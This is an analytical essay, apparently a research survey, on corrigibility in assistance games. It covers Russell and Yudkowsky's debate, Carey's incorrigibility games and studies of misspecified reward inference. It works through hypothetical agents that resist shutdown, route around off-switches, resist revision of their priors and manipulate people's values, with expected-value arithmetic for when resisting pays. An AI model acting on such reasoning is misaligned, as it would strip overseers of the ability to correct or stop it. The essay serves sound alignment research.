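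Assistance games avoid this extreme case because the designer gives the agent a model of how people choose. An agent that assumes Alice is noisily rational will not conclude that she dislikes everything she picks. Armstrong and Mindermann call such inputs normative assumptions because they cannot come from observation alone. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. This shared ground is a reason for some optimism, but the agent's final estimate still depends on assumptions that someone chose before it saw any evidence.

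### Acting now on a later view

The agent in the table prefers to stay on even before it has learned anything. It is evenly split between R₂ and R₃, so its uncertainty could not be greater, yet staying on is worth 0.95 and shutting down only 0.6. A designer therefore cannot count on a long early period in which the agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent will be just as corrigible or incorrigible as one given its final estimate as a fixed reward from the beginning.

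This overstates the similarity. The agent can foresee that it will act on its own estimate, but not whether it will settle on R₂ or R₃. While it is still learning, it has reasons that an agent with a fixed reward might lack to keep people safe and informative and to avoid irreversible steps. The conclusion is more convincing about shutdown itself, where the agent has the same preference before and after learning.

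The strength of that preference depends on what shutdown involves. Suppose the agent expects an 80% chance that people will inspect it and switch it back on unchanged. Ignoring the delay, shutdown is then worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, so the agent would gain only 0.07 by resisting. A small risk of damage or conflict could outweigh that gain. But this applies only when the agent expects to resume unchanged, and people who switch off a faulty machine usually want to change it.

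### The final estimate and changes to the prior

The agent's final estimate would be harmless if it were close to what people value. Arbital claims that it seems likely to be very far off for any prior people currently know how to write. The article accepts that a rule for learning human values is plausibly much simpler than a complete list of those values, but reports that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had immediately met fatal objections.

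Astral Codex Ten illustrates the claim with an agent that has learned to care about one human preference and nothing else. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but doesn't know what that colour is. It asks them, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The agent was uncertain about a question of value and asked the right people, but it was uncertain only about the colour.

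Arbital argues that the agent also has a reason to resist the obvious remedy, a better prior. Suppose engineers want to add the possibility that people do not want paperclips at all. The agent gives that possibility a probability of zero, so it expects the change only to lead it away from what people want. It might welcome a repair to a faulty camera, which would help it find out about colours. But it would consider a new prior as harmful as a machine certain of its reward function would consider a replacement for that function.

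The colour stays open in the agent's beliefs and conduct until the agent has its answer, but the agent has an incentive to keep the list of candidates from being revised. A weak agent may be unable to act on that incentive.

The article adds that a solution would require the agent to infer from people's attempt to shut it down that its own reasoning will end up worse than theirs, even after it has taken this inference into account. This is hard because seeing people approach the switch is evidence, and an agent normally expects to do better after learning from evidence, so it has no reason to think its updated judgment is still bad. The article compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a man must choose between two cities and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will die in whichever one he chooses. However long the man reasons, he expects his choice to be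 wrong. The article suggests some nonstandard decision theories that can represent such a situation as a starting point for research, but does not claim they would work.

### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander sent his account of the argument to both sides and published their replies in Astral Codex Ten. The two sides first disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build an agent that plays an assistance game. Alexander had reported MIRI's view that nobody does. Modern AI systems learn by making many small adjustments that improve a score, and this process has no obvious place for uncertainty about reward. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program. He gave the example of AlphaZero, which combines deep learning with an old-fashioned search through possible moves.

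Yudkowsky granted part of this but named two remaining obstacles. The first is that training that works in a limited environment may not produce the same goals in a far more intelligent system. The second is that nobody knows how to specify a goal about things in the outside world rather than about what a camera records. For example, a system could learn to produce a webcam image of paperclips without having the goal of making real ones.

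The Minecraft assistant, which appeared after this exchange, supports Russell on the narrower point, since it combined a neural network with search and played an assistance game fairly well. But its environment was a grid of known blocks, so it does not address Yudkowsky's question about goals in the outside world.

They also disagreed about what designers gain by having a machine learn people's values. Alexander had suggested that this only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to write the rules for learning and get them right the first time. Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method and proving it correct is real progress even without the answer.

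Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values would almost certainly be simpler than the values themselves. He said finding such a rule would be progress towards an aligned "Sovereign", an AI good enough that people would never need to stop it. But he denied that the rule would make an agent accept shutdown. If the rule leads to the wrong values, he argued, the agent will do better by its own standards if it extracts the information from people and then acts on its own.

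This distinction explains much of their disagreement. Russell was defending a way to get the values right, while Yudkowsky was asking what would happen if they came out wrong. Russell's square-root method has also been proved correct, but nobody has an equivalent proof for human values.

Russell then argued that the agent would allow people to switch it off. He said it should start from a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and move gradually towards the truth. If it could never learn any more, it might maximise the average reward, but in general it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that the agent can predict this and has a reason to defend itself in the meantime.

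Russell also addressed the option of staying on to learn. In the off-switch game, the agent proposes any action that might be harmful and lets the human decide, and "Do nothing, keep observing" counts as an action. An agent might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes, in which case it should propose to continue and accept a refusal. Russell asked "what's the issue?" if observing is certain to be harmless.

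This reply is correct for an agent that sees a risk in staying on and trusts people to recognise it. The error-rate condition for deferring to a fallible human shows roughly how much trust is needed. In the example, staying on is worth 0.35 more than shutting down. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that staying on would instead leave people 0.5 worse off than shutdown. If people always judge this correctly, the agent expects to gain 0.005 by asking. But if they would decide wrongly more than about 1.4% of the time, the agent does better to stay on without asking.

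The reply also depends on which harms the agent can consider. The paperclip agent might consider whether it is blocking a railway line, but not whether making paperclips is a bad idea, because none of its candidate reward functions allows for that. It may also conclude from its model of the world that people who want it switched off because of the paperclips are making a mistake.

Russell thought this example made the objection unfair. An agent could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has zero probability. In his view, this just repeats the familiar point that an agent with a fixed objective will not want people to switch it off.

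He also considered a less extreme error, in which the prior excludes people's true reward but includes one that is 0.1% different, by which he meant that an agent maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. They would probably still do far better than they could without its help. Alexander had written that the argument applies just as much to an agent whose objective is 0.1% different from people's, but he did not define the difference by its results. A reward function that closely resembles people's values can still lead to very different results. It might match their values in a thousand respects but omit one, and an agent that maximised it could sacrifice the omitted one completely.

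Arbital itself lists some cases in which a minor difference need not cause conflict. The best outcome by the agent's standards might also be the best by people's, or good enough that they would not object to it. The agent might also expect to lose more by fighting than it would gain. The risk of conflict therefore depends on how large the error is likely to be, and Yudkowsky did not accept Russell's figure for it. He expected any rule people know how to state to lead to an average reward so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

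Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky gave an argument that could settle the size of the error. Russell described how good the result would be if the error were small, and Yudkowsky asserted that the error would be enormous. Alexander took neither side but thought they were divided over whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. He found Yudkowsky's position sound if this could happen and Russell's sound if it could not. He added that Russell seemed to agree that this question was making it hard for the two sides to converge.

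### Whether the fault lies with the prior

Some defenders of reward uncertainty argue that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. They point out that the agent in the original example gives people's true values zero probability, a prior that no advocate of assistance games would recommend. An agent whose prior includes the true values may still refuse to shut down because it expects to do more for people by staying on. If it is right, shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards.

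If a fully updated agent is wrong, something must have given it false beliefs. The cause could be an error in its code, but such an error could ruin almost any approach to safety. It could also be competitive pressure, since developers may select for systems that get things done more strongly than for accurate beliefs or calibrated uncertainty. A developer who took the time to calibrate an agent well might lose out to one who did not. On this view, the real problems are a wrong prior and the effort needed to keep an agent's beliefs accurate, and neither is specific to deference.

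Other researchers accept most of this diagnosis but find it worrying. They became interested in corrigibility because they expect value learning to go wrong, either through a bad prior or because behaviour cannot identify what people want. They hoped a corrigible agent would let people recover from such mistakes. But if the agent accepts correction only while it is uncertain, and its uncertainty resolves harmlessly only when the prior is right, then designers still have to get value learning right. Assuming a correct prior leaves out the case in which people would need the off-switch.

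This second position seems to me the better account of what the argument establishes, though "establishes" needs a qualification.

The argument applies once the agent has nothing more to learn, which may not happen for a long time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* does not find the problem very compelling, but grants that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is information left to gain. An agent with modest abilities and much to learn could have information left to gain for as long as it is in use.

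A more modest hope is that people can keep improving the prior as AI advances. Cognitive science might supply better models of how people choose, so that at each stage the best estimate of human values is good enough for the AI systems of the time. This could be a reasonable stopgap if it only had to work briefly, or if AI systems did much of the research.

Rachel Freedman, an AI researcher, agrees that wrong models of people are a severe problem for assistance games and other ways of learning rewards. She suggests cognitive science as one response, but thinks it could never remove the errors completely without a full simulation of human minds. She prefers systems that tolerate a wrong model, perhaps by staying uncertain about which of several models of human behaviour is right.

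The objection about resistance also applies to the plan to keep improving the prior. Engineers would have to make each improvement to systems that are already running, and a capable system would have a reason to prevent the change. They could leave the running system alone and build a successor with a better prior, but they would then have to switch off or outcompete the old one. A designer could also have the agent treat new findings in cognitive science as evidence, so that nobody had to edit the agent, but its prior over possible findings would be just as hard to change.

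### If the prior is good enough

Russell and Yudkowsky both accept that an agent with nothing left to learn acts on its average estimate. Russell denies that a sensible prior would lead that estimate far from human values, or that an agent would stay on to learn without permission if this might do harm. Yudkowsky accepts all five premises of the argument and thinks the argument against corrigibility would hold even if the agent's final estimate were correct, since the agent would still refuse to shut down.

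In that case, its refusal would usually be good for people. If its prior and its model of human behaviour are right, it resists only when it expects shutdown to be worse by people's own standards. In the example, people who switched it off would end up with 0.6 when they could have had 0.95. The agent would also have little reason to hurry. If it expected to act for a billion years, a thousand years of learning would take up only a millionth of that time, so it could investigate even quite unlikely possibilities before doing anything drastic.

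People would get what they value, but their decisions would no longer determine what the agent does. They would also have to judge the prior in advance, because an agent with a bad prior would refuse shutdown just as firmly as one with a good prior. Suppose an agent that resists shutdown is worth 0.95 to them if its prior is good and 0 if its prior is bad, while one that accepts shutdown is worth 0.6 either way. They should prefer the agent that resists only if they are more than 63% sure that its prior is good. If a bad prior would instead lead to a catastrophe worth −10, they would need to be about 97% sure.

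## Priors and reward models that leave out the true values

Experience cannot correct a prior that gives the true reward function zero probability, because under Bayes' rule a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero. If none of Rob's candidate reward functions lets Alice care about dogs, he will still give that possibility zero probability after a thousand complaints about dogs.

### When every candidate is wrong

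Rob's probabilities still have to add up to one, so the complaints only shift probability among the candidates he has. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where it ends up, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with the first study of the question. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains his result with two candidates that are both false. As observations accumulate, the agent's probability approaches one for the candidate with the smaller relative entropy from the person's real behaviour, which is roughly the one that fits the data less badly.

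An example with invented figures shows how fast this can happen. Alice picks a central hotel over a quiet one 60% of the time. Rob starts with two candidates that he considers equally likely. Under one, she strongly prefers central hotels and picks them 80% of the time. Under the other, she prefers quiet hotels and picks central ones 30% of the time. Each central choice multiplies the odds of the first candidate by 0.8/0.3, and each quiet choice multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. After 100 choices, 60 of them central, the odds are about 6,000 to 1 for the first candidate, although neither candidate matches Alice's 60% rate.

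Rob is almost certain of a false answer, so he books the central hotel without asking Alice. Suppose that Alice is noisily rational with β equal to 1. Choosing central hotels 80% of the time would then mean that a central location is worth 1.39 to her, while her real rate of 60% means that it is worth 0.41. If the central hotel costs more, and the extra money is worth 1 to her, she would be better off in the quiet one. Rob expects the central hotel to leave her 0.39 better off. By the error-rate condition for deferring to a fallible human, he would let her decide only if she made fewer than one mistake in about 1,300 decisions.

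Rob has enough evidence to see that something is wrong. If the first candidate were true, the chance of 60 or fewer central choices in 100 would be less than one in 100,000. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so Rob would have to check separately whether any of them fits the evidence.

The result also depends on luck: if Alice had happened to pick the central hotel 55 times instead of 60, the odds would have been about 11 to 1 for the quiet candidate. In the long run, the closer candidate wins. But when two candidates are equally bad, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that a Bayesian may become strongly convinced that one is better. It also describes a classification problem with an infinite-dimensional model in which most of the probability stays on bad candidates forever, though not always on the same ones.

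Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that Berk's conclusion holds for many models of that size. But Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show with examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that it needs assumptions beyond the usual ones. Without them, the posterior may not settle even on the nearest false candidate.

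The nearest candidate can also depend on the agent's own behaviour. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect what they observe. For these learners, a candidate's distance from the truth depends on how often the learner takes each action. If Rob mostly offers Alice hotels for business trips, he will settle on the candidate that best predicts her choices on business trips, even if another would better predict her choices on holidays.

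### A sign error and an off-switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show how such errors can affect shutdown. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At each step she recommends an action, which the agent may follow or ignore. Nine agents in ten have the correct reward function. The tenth has a sign error in the formula that turns θ into reward, and its model does not allow for such errors.

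| Action | True reward if θ = 0 | True reward if θ = 1 | Faulty agent's reward if θ = 0 | Faulty agent's reward if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first game has no off-switch. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it believes this action is better for either value of θ. Its prior over θ is correct, and it is as unsure of θ as it should be, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. It can also attribute a recommendation to play safe to chance, since it assumes people occasionally recommend something at random.

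In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 points in each of these cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the expected value would be −0.6, so the human has no strategy that makes the game worth playing.

Carey then adds a state, reached after the agent starts on the risky action, in which the human can order a shutdown worth 0. The faulty agent thinks carrying on is worth either 2 or 54, so it ignores the order, and the contribution of −2.5 remains.

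In the next version, programmers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent starts the risky one. The nine sound agents earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9.

The improvement disappears when the agent can reach the risky payoff by a route that avoids the state with the off-switch. The hard-coded rule applies only in that state, and the faulty reward function determines whether the agent goes there. The faulty agent accounts for the chance that people order a shutdown by mistake, so it calculates a slightly higher reward for the route where nobody can give that order. It takes that route, and the 50-point loss returns in 5% of cases.

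Changing the reward for shutdown does not reliably help. If the reward is large, the sound agents shut down as well and the human gets nothing. Carey also tries a shutdown reward equal to what the agent would have expected from continuing. This restores the winning strategy if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the agent's reward. But if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, perhaps because the agent can reuse the switch's parts, the agent avoids it and the expected value is negative again.

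These games show that this failure is possible, not that it is common. Carey chose the one-in-ten error rate, and engineers would probably notice an agent whose reward function had a reversed sign. But small changes to the games would produce the same failure from a wrong prior, which is much harder to spot. The theorems that favour deference assume that the agent's posterior over θ is correct, which is not the case when the agent has the wrong reward function or the wrong prior.

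Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code engineers can verify, inside an agent that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey also thinks such a system could probably be described as an assistance game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes an argument about agents that treat their goals as settled. It calls the uncertain agent of the off-switch game the strongest reply to that argument, but cites Carey's objection that a wrong prior can leave such an agent incorrigible.

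### Robots with too few features, and too many

Milli and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong model by comparing two robots that receive orders from a person. One obeys every order, while the other estimates the person's reward from the orders and does whatever is best by that estimate. The second robot's autonomy advantage is the reward it earns minus the reward the first earns.

With a correct model, the best possible estimating robot never has a negative autonomy advantage on average, because it can always carry out the person's order and departs from it only when it expects to gain. If the person makes mistakes, the robot does better than an obedient one and eventually follows only the orders that really are best. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its advantage, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence.

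In the paper's simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions in each round. Each action has ten features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ. Milli and colleagues mostly studied a robot that has no prior and estimates θ by maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable.

This robot behaves the same even if it has the wrong β, and so misjudges how error-prone the person is. Its estimated weights are then all too large or too small by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change the behaviour of the theoretically best robot, because that robot uses β to decide how much the orders should count relative to its prior.

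Mistakes about the features matter more. A robot with surplus features obeys more often than it would with the correct model, but it still achieves more reward than a blindly obedient robot because it can learn that the extra features have no weight. A robot that lacks some of the features obeys too seldom, because orders that reflect a missing feature look like mistakes to it. Its autonomy advantage can be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

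The hotel example shows that new situations may not keep an agent asking if its model leaves out the feature that makes them new. After 99 readings about central hotels, Rob still had a good reason to consult Alice about one that allowed dogs, because he knew that he knew nothing about her attitude to dogs. If his model has no feature for dogs, he treats the hotel as just another central one, worth 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Δ is then about 0.00000001 instead of 0.40, so with a fee of 0.01 for asking, he books the hotel without consulting her.

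Suppose that Alice is allergic, so the hotel is worth −3 to her, and she tells Rob so. He takes this as one more noisy reading about central hotels, which lowers his estimate from 1 to 0.96. If every later hotel is the same kind and she makes the same complaint each time, he makes 25 bad bookings before Δ rises above the fee and he asks her. After 34 complaints his estimate for central hotels drops below zero, and he wrongly concludes that Alice dislikes them, without ever recognizing that her complaints reflect something new.

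Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that it is missing features. For an initial period, ten rounds in their simulations, the robot obeys every order. For each order, it also estimates the feature weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. A robot with enough features can nearly always find weights that make the ordered action the best choice. But if a robot choosing among ten hotels knows only their prices, it will always rank the cheapest or the most expensive first, so repeated orders for mid-priced hotels are evidence that Alice cares about something it does not represent. If too many orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

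Carey objects that the check depends on how the robot classifies actions. For example, a robot might treat a better action and a worse one as the same action, and always perform the worse one. If a person orders the better action every time, the robot interprets each order as the only action it recognises, so its predictions look perfect and it passes the check. It then performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was to shut down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

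The check also misses any error that doesn't show up during the initial period. If none of Rob's first ten hotels allowed dogs, he would pass, and he would meet his first dog-friendly hotel after the check had ended. A check that continued would catch the error in far fewer than 25 bookings, because four complaints in a row, each 4 points below his prediction, would be very unlikely if his model were right. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

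### Making the prior broad

The finding about surplus features supports Russell's reply to Yudkowsky that an agent should start from a weak prior, one that rules out very little.

Carey argues that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so engineers would need approximations, which could contain their own errors. *AssistanceZero* notes that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings, partly because they regard planning under reward uncertainty as computationally intractable.

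The Minecraft assistant in that paper is evidence that approximations can work well. Its network represents about 10^400 possible houses without listing them, using only 11,000 probabilities, one for each type of block at each location. But the assistant is quick to help because it has learned from a collection of houses which designs are likely. If all 10^400 houses were equally likely, it would need at least 1,300 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. An agent with a uniform prior would keep deferring for a long time and would not be very useful for much of it.

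Even a huge set of candidate goals can leave out what a person values. Each of the 10^400 goals is an arrangement of blocks, so none describes a player who would rather practise building alone. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this point more generally. It accepts that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but argues that the agent is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent what she values.

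### How much a small error costs

A prior that must leave something out can perhaps still include a reward function close enough to the true one, as in Russell's 0.1% example in Astral Codex Ten. He claims that people would then lose almost nothing, which is correct for one kind of small error. If the agent misjudges the value of every possible plan by at most 0.001, people lose at most 0.002, because the agent might overrate the plan it chooses by 0.001 and underrate the best plan by 0.001.

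An error that is small on average gives no such guarantee. An agent might have to choose among 1,000 plans, each worth between 0 and 1 except one worth −10. It values the other 999 correctly but thinks the bad one is worth 2. Its average error is only 0.012, yet it chooses the bad plan, because picking the highest score favors plans the agent has overrated. Russell's claim assumes an error of the first kind.

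Researchers otherwise sympathetic to assistance games worry that the margin for error could be narrow. A slightly wrong model of how people behave might lead to a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful agent that maximised that reward might do something catastrophic. The agent would also refuse to be switched off, which would narrow the margin further.

The worry has a plausible answer for the most obvious disasters. People give so much evidence that they do not want to be killed that only a very strange model would fail to learn this. The worry is harder to answer for outcomes that nobody can yet bring about. An agent that learns only from what people do has to infer how they rank distant futures from actions that barely affect those futures, so its conclusions could depend heavily on small details of its model. People can also say which futures they would hate, but somebody would have to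 build a good model of speech for the agent to learn from what they say.

### Small errors in the model of the human

Several papers have studied how much an error in the model of human behaviour affects the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a robot's mistaken assumption about how people are irrational harms reward inference much more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because another is too far ahead for her to consider. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better.

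In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the robot's model of it can lead the robot to infer a reward far from the true one. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the robot happens to observe, which they think is unlikely in practice.

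They also proved a more encouraging result under strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that a person's choices respond steadily to reward, so someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become better. The expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters is then at most a constant times the average gap between the person's real behaviour and the model of it.

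To test this on people, Hong and colleagues had ten players land a spacecraft in a simple video game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sign of sudden failure. But the only unknown in the reward was the landing pad's position, a single number, so the inference had few ways to go wrong. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, and warn that anyone relying on the bound in such a case could get a catastrophically bad result without knowing it.

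The results are less encouraging when the reward can be any function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models of behaviour tolerate. A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still correctly infers the best behaviour if the person's most likely action is always the best one, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. To rank all courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy she is, which agrees with what Milli and colleagues found about β.

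None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how actions affect the world or about the discount factor. The 2022 paper required the inferred reward to have exactly the right consequences, and left open whether a small mistake would do only a little damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true reward.

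Points gained on entering a room and lost on leaving it cancel out only under the right discount factor. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.98 per day and the agent assumes it is 0.99. If 5,000 such points cancel out by the agent's calculation, a reward function with them fits her behaviour exactly as well as one without them. Under her real discount factor, they leave 1% of 5,000, or 50 points, for every day she ends in the room, which could easily outweigh everything she cares about. A smaller gap between the discount factors would not help, because the number of points could be arbitrarily large.

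This is a worst case, and a learner need not choose a reward function with such an odd feature. Skalse and Abate also measure error in a way that ignores how much is at stake. Two people who choose the central hotel 51% and 49% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so mistaking one for the other counts as a very large error. That mistake would do little harm if they barely care which hotel they get, and would be serious only if they care a great deal and choose very erratically. But Skalse and Abate have good reason to reject the distance that Hong and colleagues used, since two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders.

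More recent work also finds that guarantees depend on what the learner assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that she will eventually do about as well as possible, it cannot in general recover all her preferences, because she need not reveal how she ranks the options she rejects. Assuming noisy rationality bounds the error, but the paper acknowledges that this assumption requires people to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which real people do not do. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that cannot see the whole situation and has an imperfect model of how it changes. The error in its inferred reward comes partly from limited data and partly from the faulty model, and collecting more comparisons does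 not by itself remove the error from the model.

Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of these failures by restricting the set of possible reward functions, for example by ruling out enormous bonuses for entering rooms. They add that this is not straightforward, because the true reward has to stay in the set. Restricting the set therefore conflicts with the advice to make the prior broad. A designer could compromise by giving the strange candidates a low probability instead of zero. But if a strange candidate and a sensible one predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour won't change the relative odds the designer gave them.

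## Human values that change, conflict or are not yet formed

A designer can include the true θ in the prior only if there is a true θ. The standard assistance game assumes one exists, but people change their minds, have to try some things before they know whether they like them, and sometimes cannot say which of two goods matters more.

### Values that drift

Changing values can keep an agent deferring, because they make what it has learned go out of date. Suppose that the worth of an action to Alice moves up or down at random at every step, with a variance of 0.04. As in the earlier example, the agent's belief starts with a standard deviation σ of 2, and it gets one reading per step with a noise variance of 4. Each reading reduces the agent's uncertainty, and each movement adds some back. The variance just before a decision, P, settles where the two balance:

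P = 4P / (P + 4) + 0.04

The term 4P / (P + 4) is the variance left after a reading, and 0.04 is the variance that the next movement adds. The solution is about 0.42, so σ settles near 0.65. With a mean of 1, the formula for Δ gives an incentive to defer of about 0.017. These figures are worked examples and do not come from a published paper.

With a fixed θ and a penalty of 0.01 for asking, the agent stopped asking after eleven readings. With this much drift, it never stops, and it also tolerates more human error. If there is no penalty for asking, it keeps deferring to a noisily rational human as long as β is below 0.21, whereas with a fixed θ that limit falls towards zero.

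If drift is slower, with a variance below about 0.026 per step, Δ settles under the fee and the agent stops asking. But if the agent also stops observing, its uncertainty grows again. At a variance of 0.01 per step, Δ settles at about 0.002, and about fifteen steps without a reading would raise it back above 0.01.

All of this depends on the designer telling the agent that values drift. An agent that assumes a fixed θ gives Alice's oldest choices as much weight as her latest ones. After 99 readings it calculates a standard error of 0.2, but with a drift variance of 0.04 the typical error is about 1.2. It stops asking after eleven readings, as before, and then acts on an average of Alice's past values.

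*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets θ change in every round. Its benchmark is the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. On average, its learning algorithms eventually earn the human and assistant at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that reward, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The human still sees θ in every round, and the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The guarantee can therefore cover tastes that change with the seasons, but it excludes changes caused by the assistant. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

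### New values or noisy answers

An agent that allows for drift has to decide how much to change its estimate when an answer changes. With the figures above, a new reading moves the estimate by about a tenth of the gap between what the agent expected and what it saw. If the designer had set the drift variance at 1 instead of 0.04, the same reading would move it by about two fifths of the gap.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's moral answers change. They repeatedly asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in factors such as life years gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions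 over up to two weeks, the answer to the same question changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. People changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

A noisily rational person with a fixed θ would also change her answer most often when the options were close, so this alone is not evidence that values drift. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant noise would lower agreement equally regardless of the gap between sessions, so some people probably did change how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could result from reflection or from boredom with the survey.

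With enough data, an agent could estimate how much of the variation in a person's answers is drift and how much is noise, but it could not tell from the answers which changes the person would endorse. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average or something else, and think the answer depends on why the preference changed.

### Whose values count, and the incentive to change them

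Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, study this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), for an AI system that can affect what people want. Their model has the usual states, actions and transitions, but the person's reward parameter θ can change from step to step, and the system's actions can influence that change. They treat θ as the person's whole "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ can be used to evaluate every action, including actions taken while the person has a different θ.

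In their main example, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system leaves him alone. In his natural state, he values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown the theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values being shown them at 100.

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob reports at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone brings 30. Showing him conspiracies at every step brings −100 + 100 + 100, or 100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If a person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than the highest it could be without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead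 will always bring the change about.

The example also shows how the off-switch theorem can fail. If the system had to ask Bob before every action, he would refuse each time and the total would be 30. Asking therefore lowers the total by 70, although Bob makes no mistakes. He judges the proposal by his present values, while the system counts the values he will have later. The theorem assumes that the human and the agent apply the same reward function, which is no longer true when θ can change between the question and the result.

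One remedy is to count only the values Bob starts with, but this can cause what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it ignores his new wishes and converts him back. Periodically relearning his reward function may not help, because a person whose values are locked in will keep asking for what those values favour.

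Counting only a person's initial values does not remove the incentive to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but becoming one would change his values and he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the reward under his new values is −10 per step.

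Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| How the system judges what happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each step by the person's values at that step | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Everything by her final values | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Everything by her initial values | It can lock in old values |
| By the values she would have had without the system | It cannot help her values improve beyond that |
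| Each step by her values at that step, with no influence on them allowed | It often has to do nothing |
| Only the next step, by her present values | It is less capable, and can still influence her |
| Everything by one chosen set of values | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Choose only among plans that all her possible values rank at least as high as inaction | It often has to do nothing |

Clickbait shows why planning only one step ahead is not enough. It raises a user's reward now but lowers her trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead serves it, while one that plans further ahead might not. Bob's case is the reverse, because a system that plans only one step ahead would leave him in his natural state.

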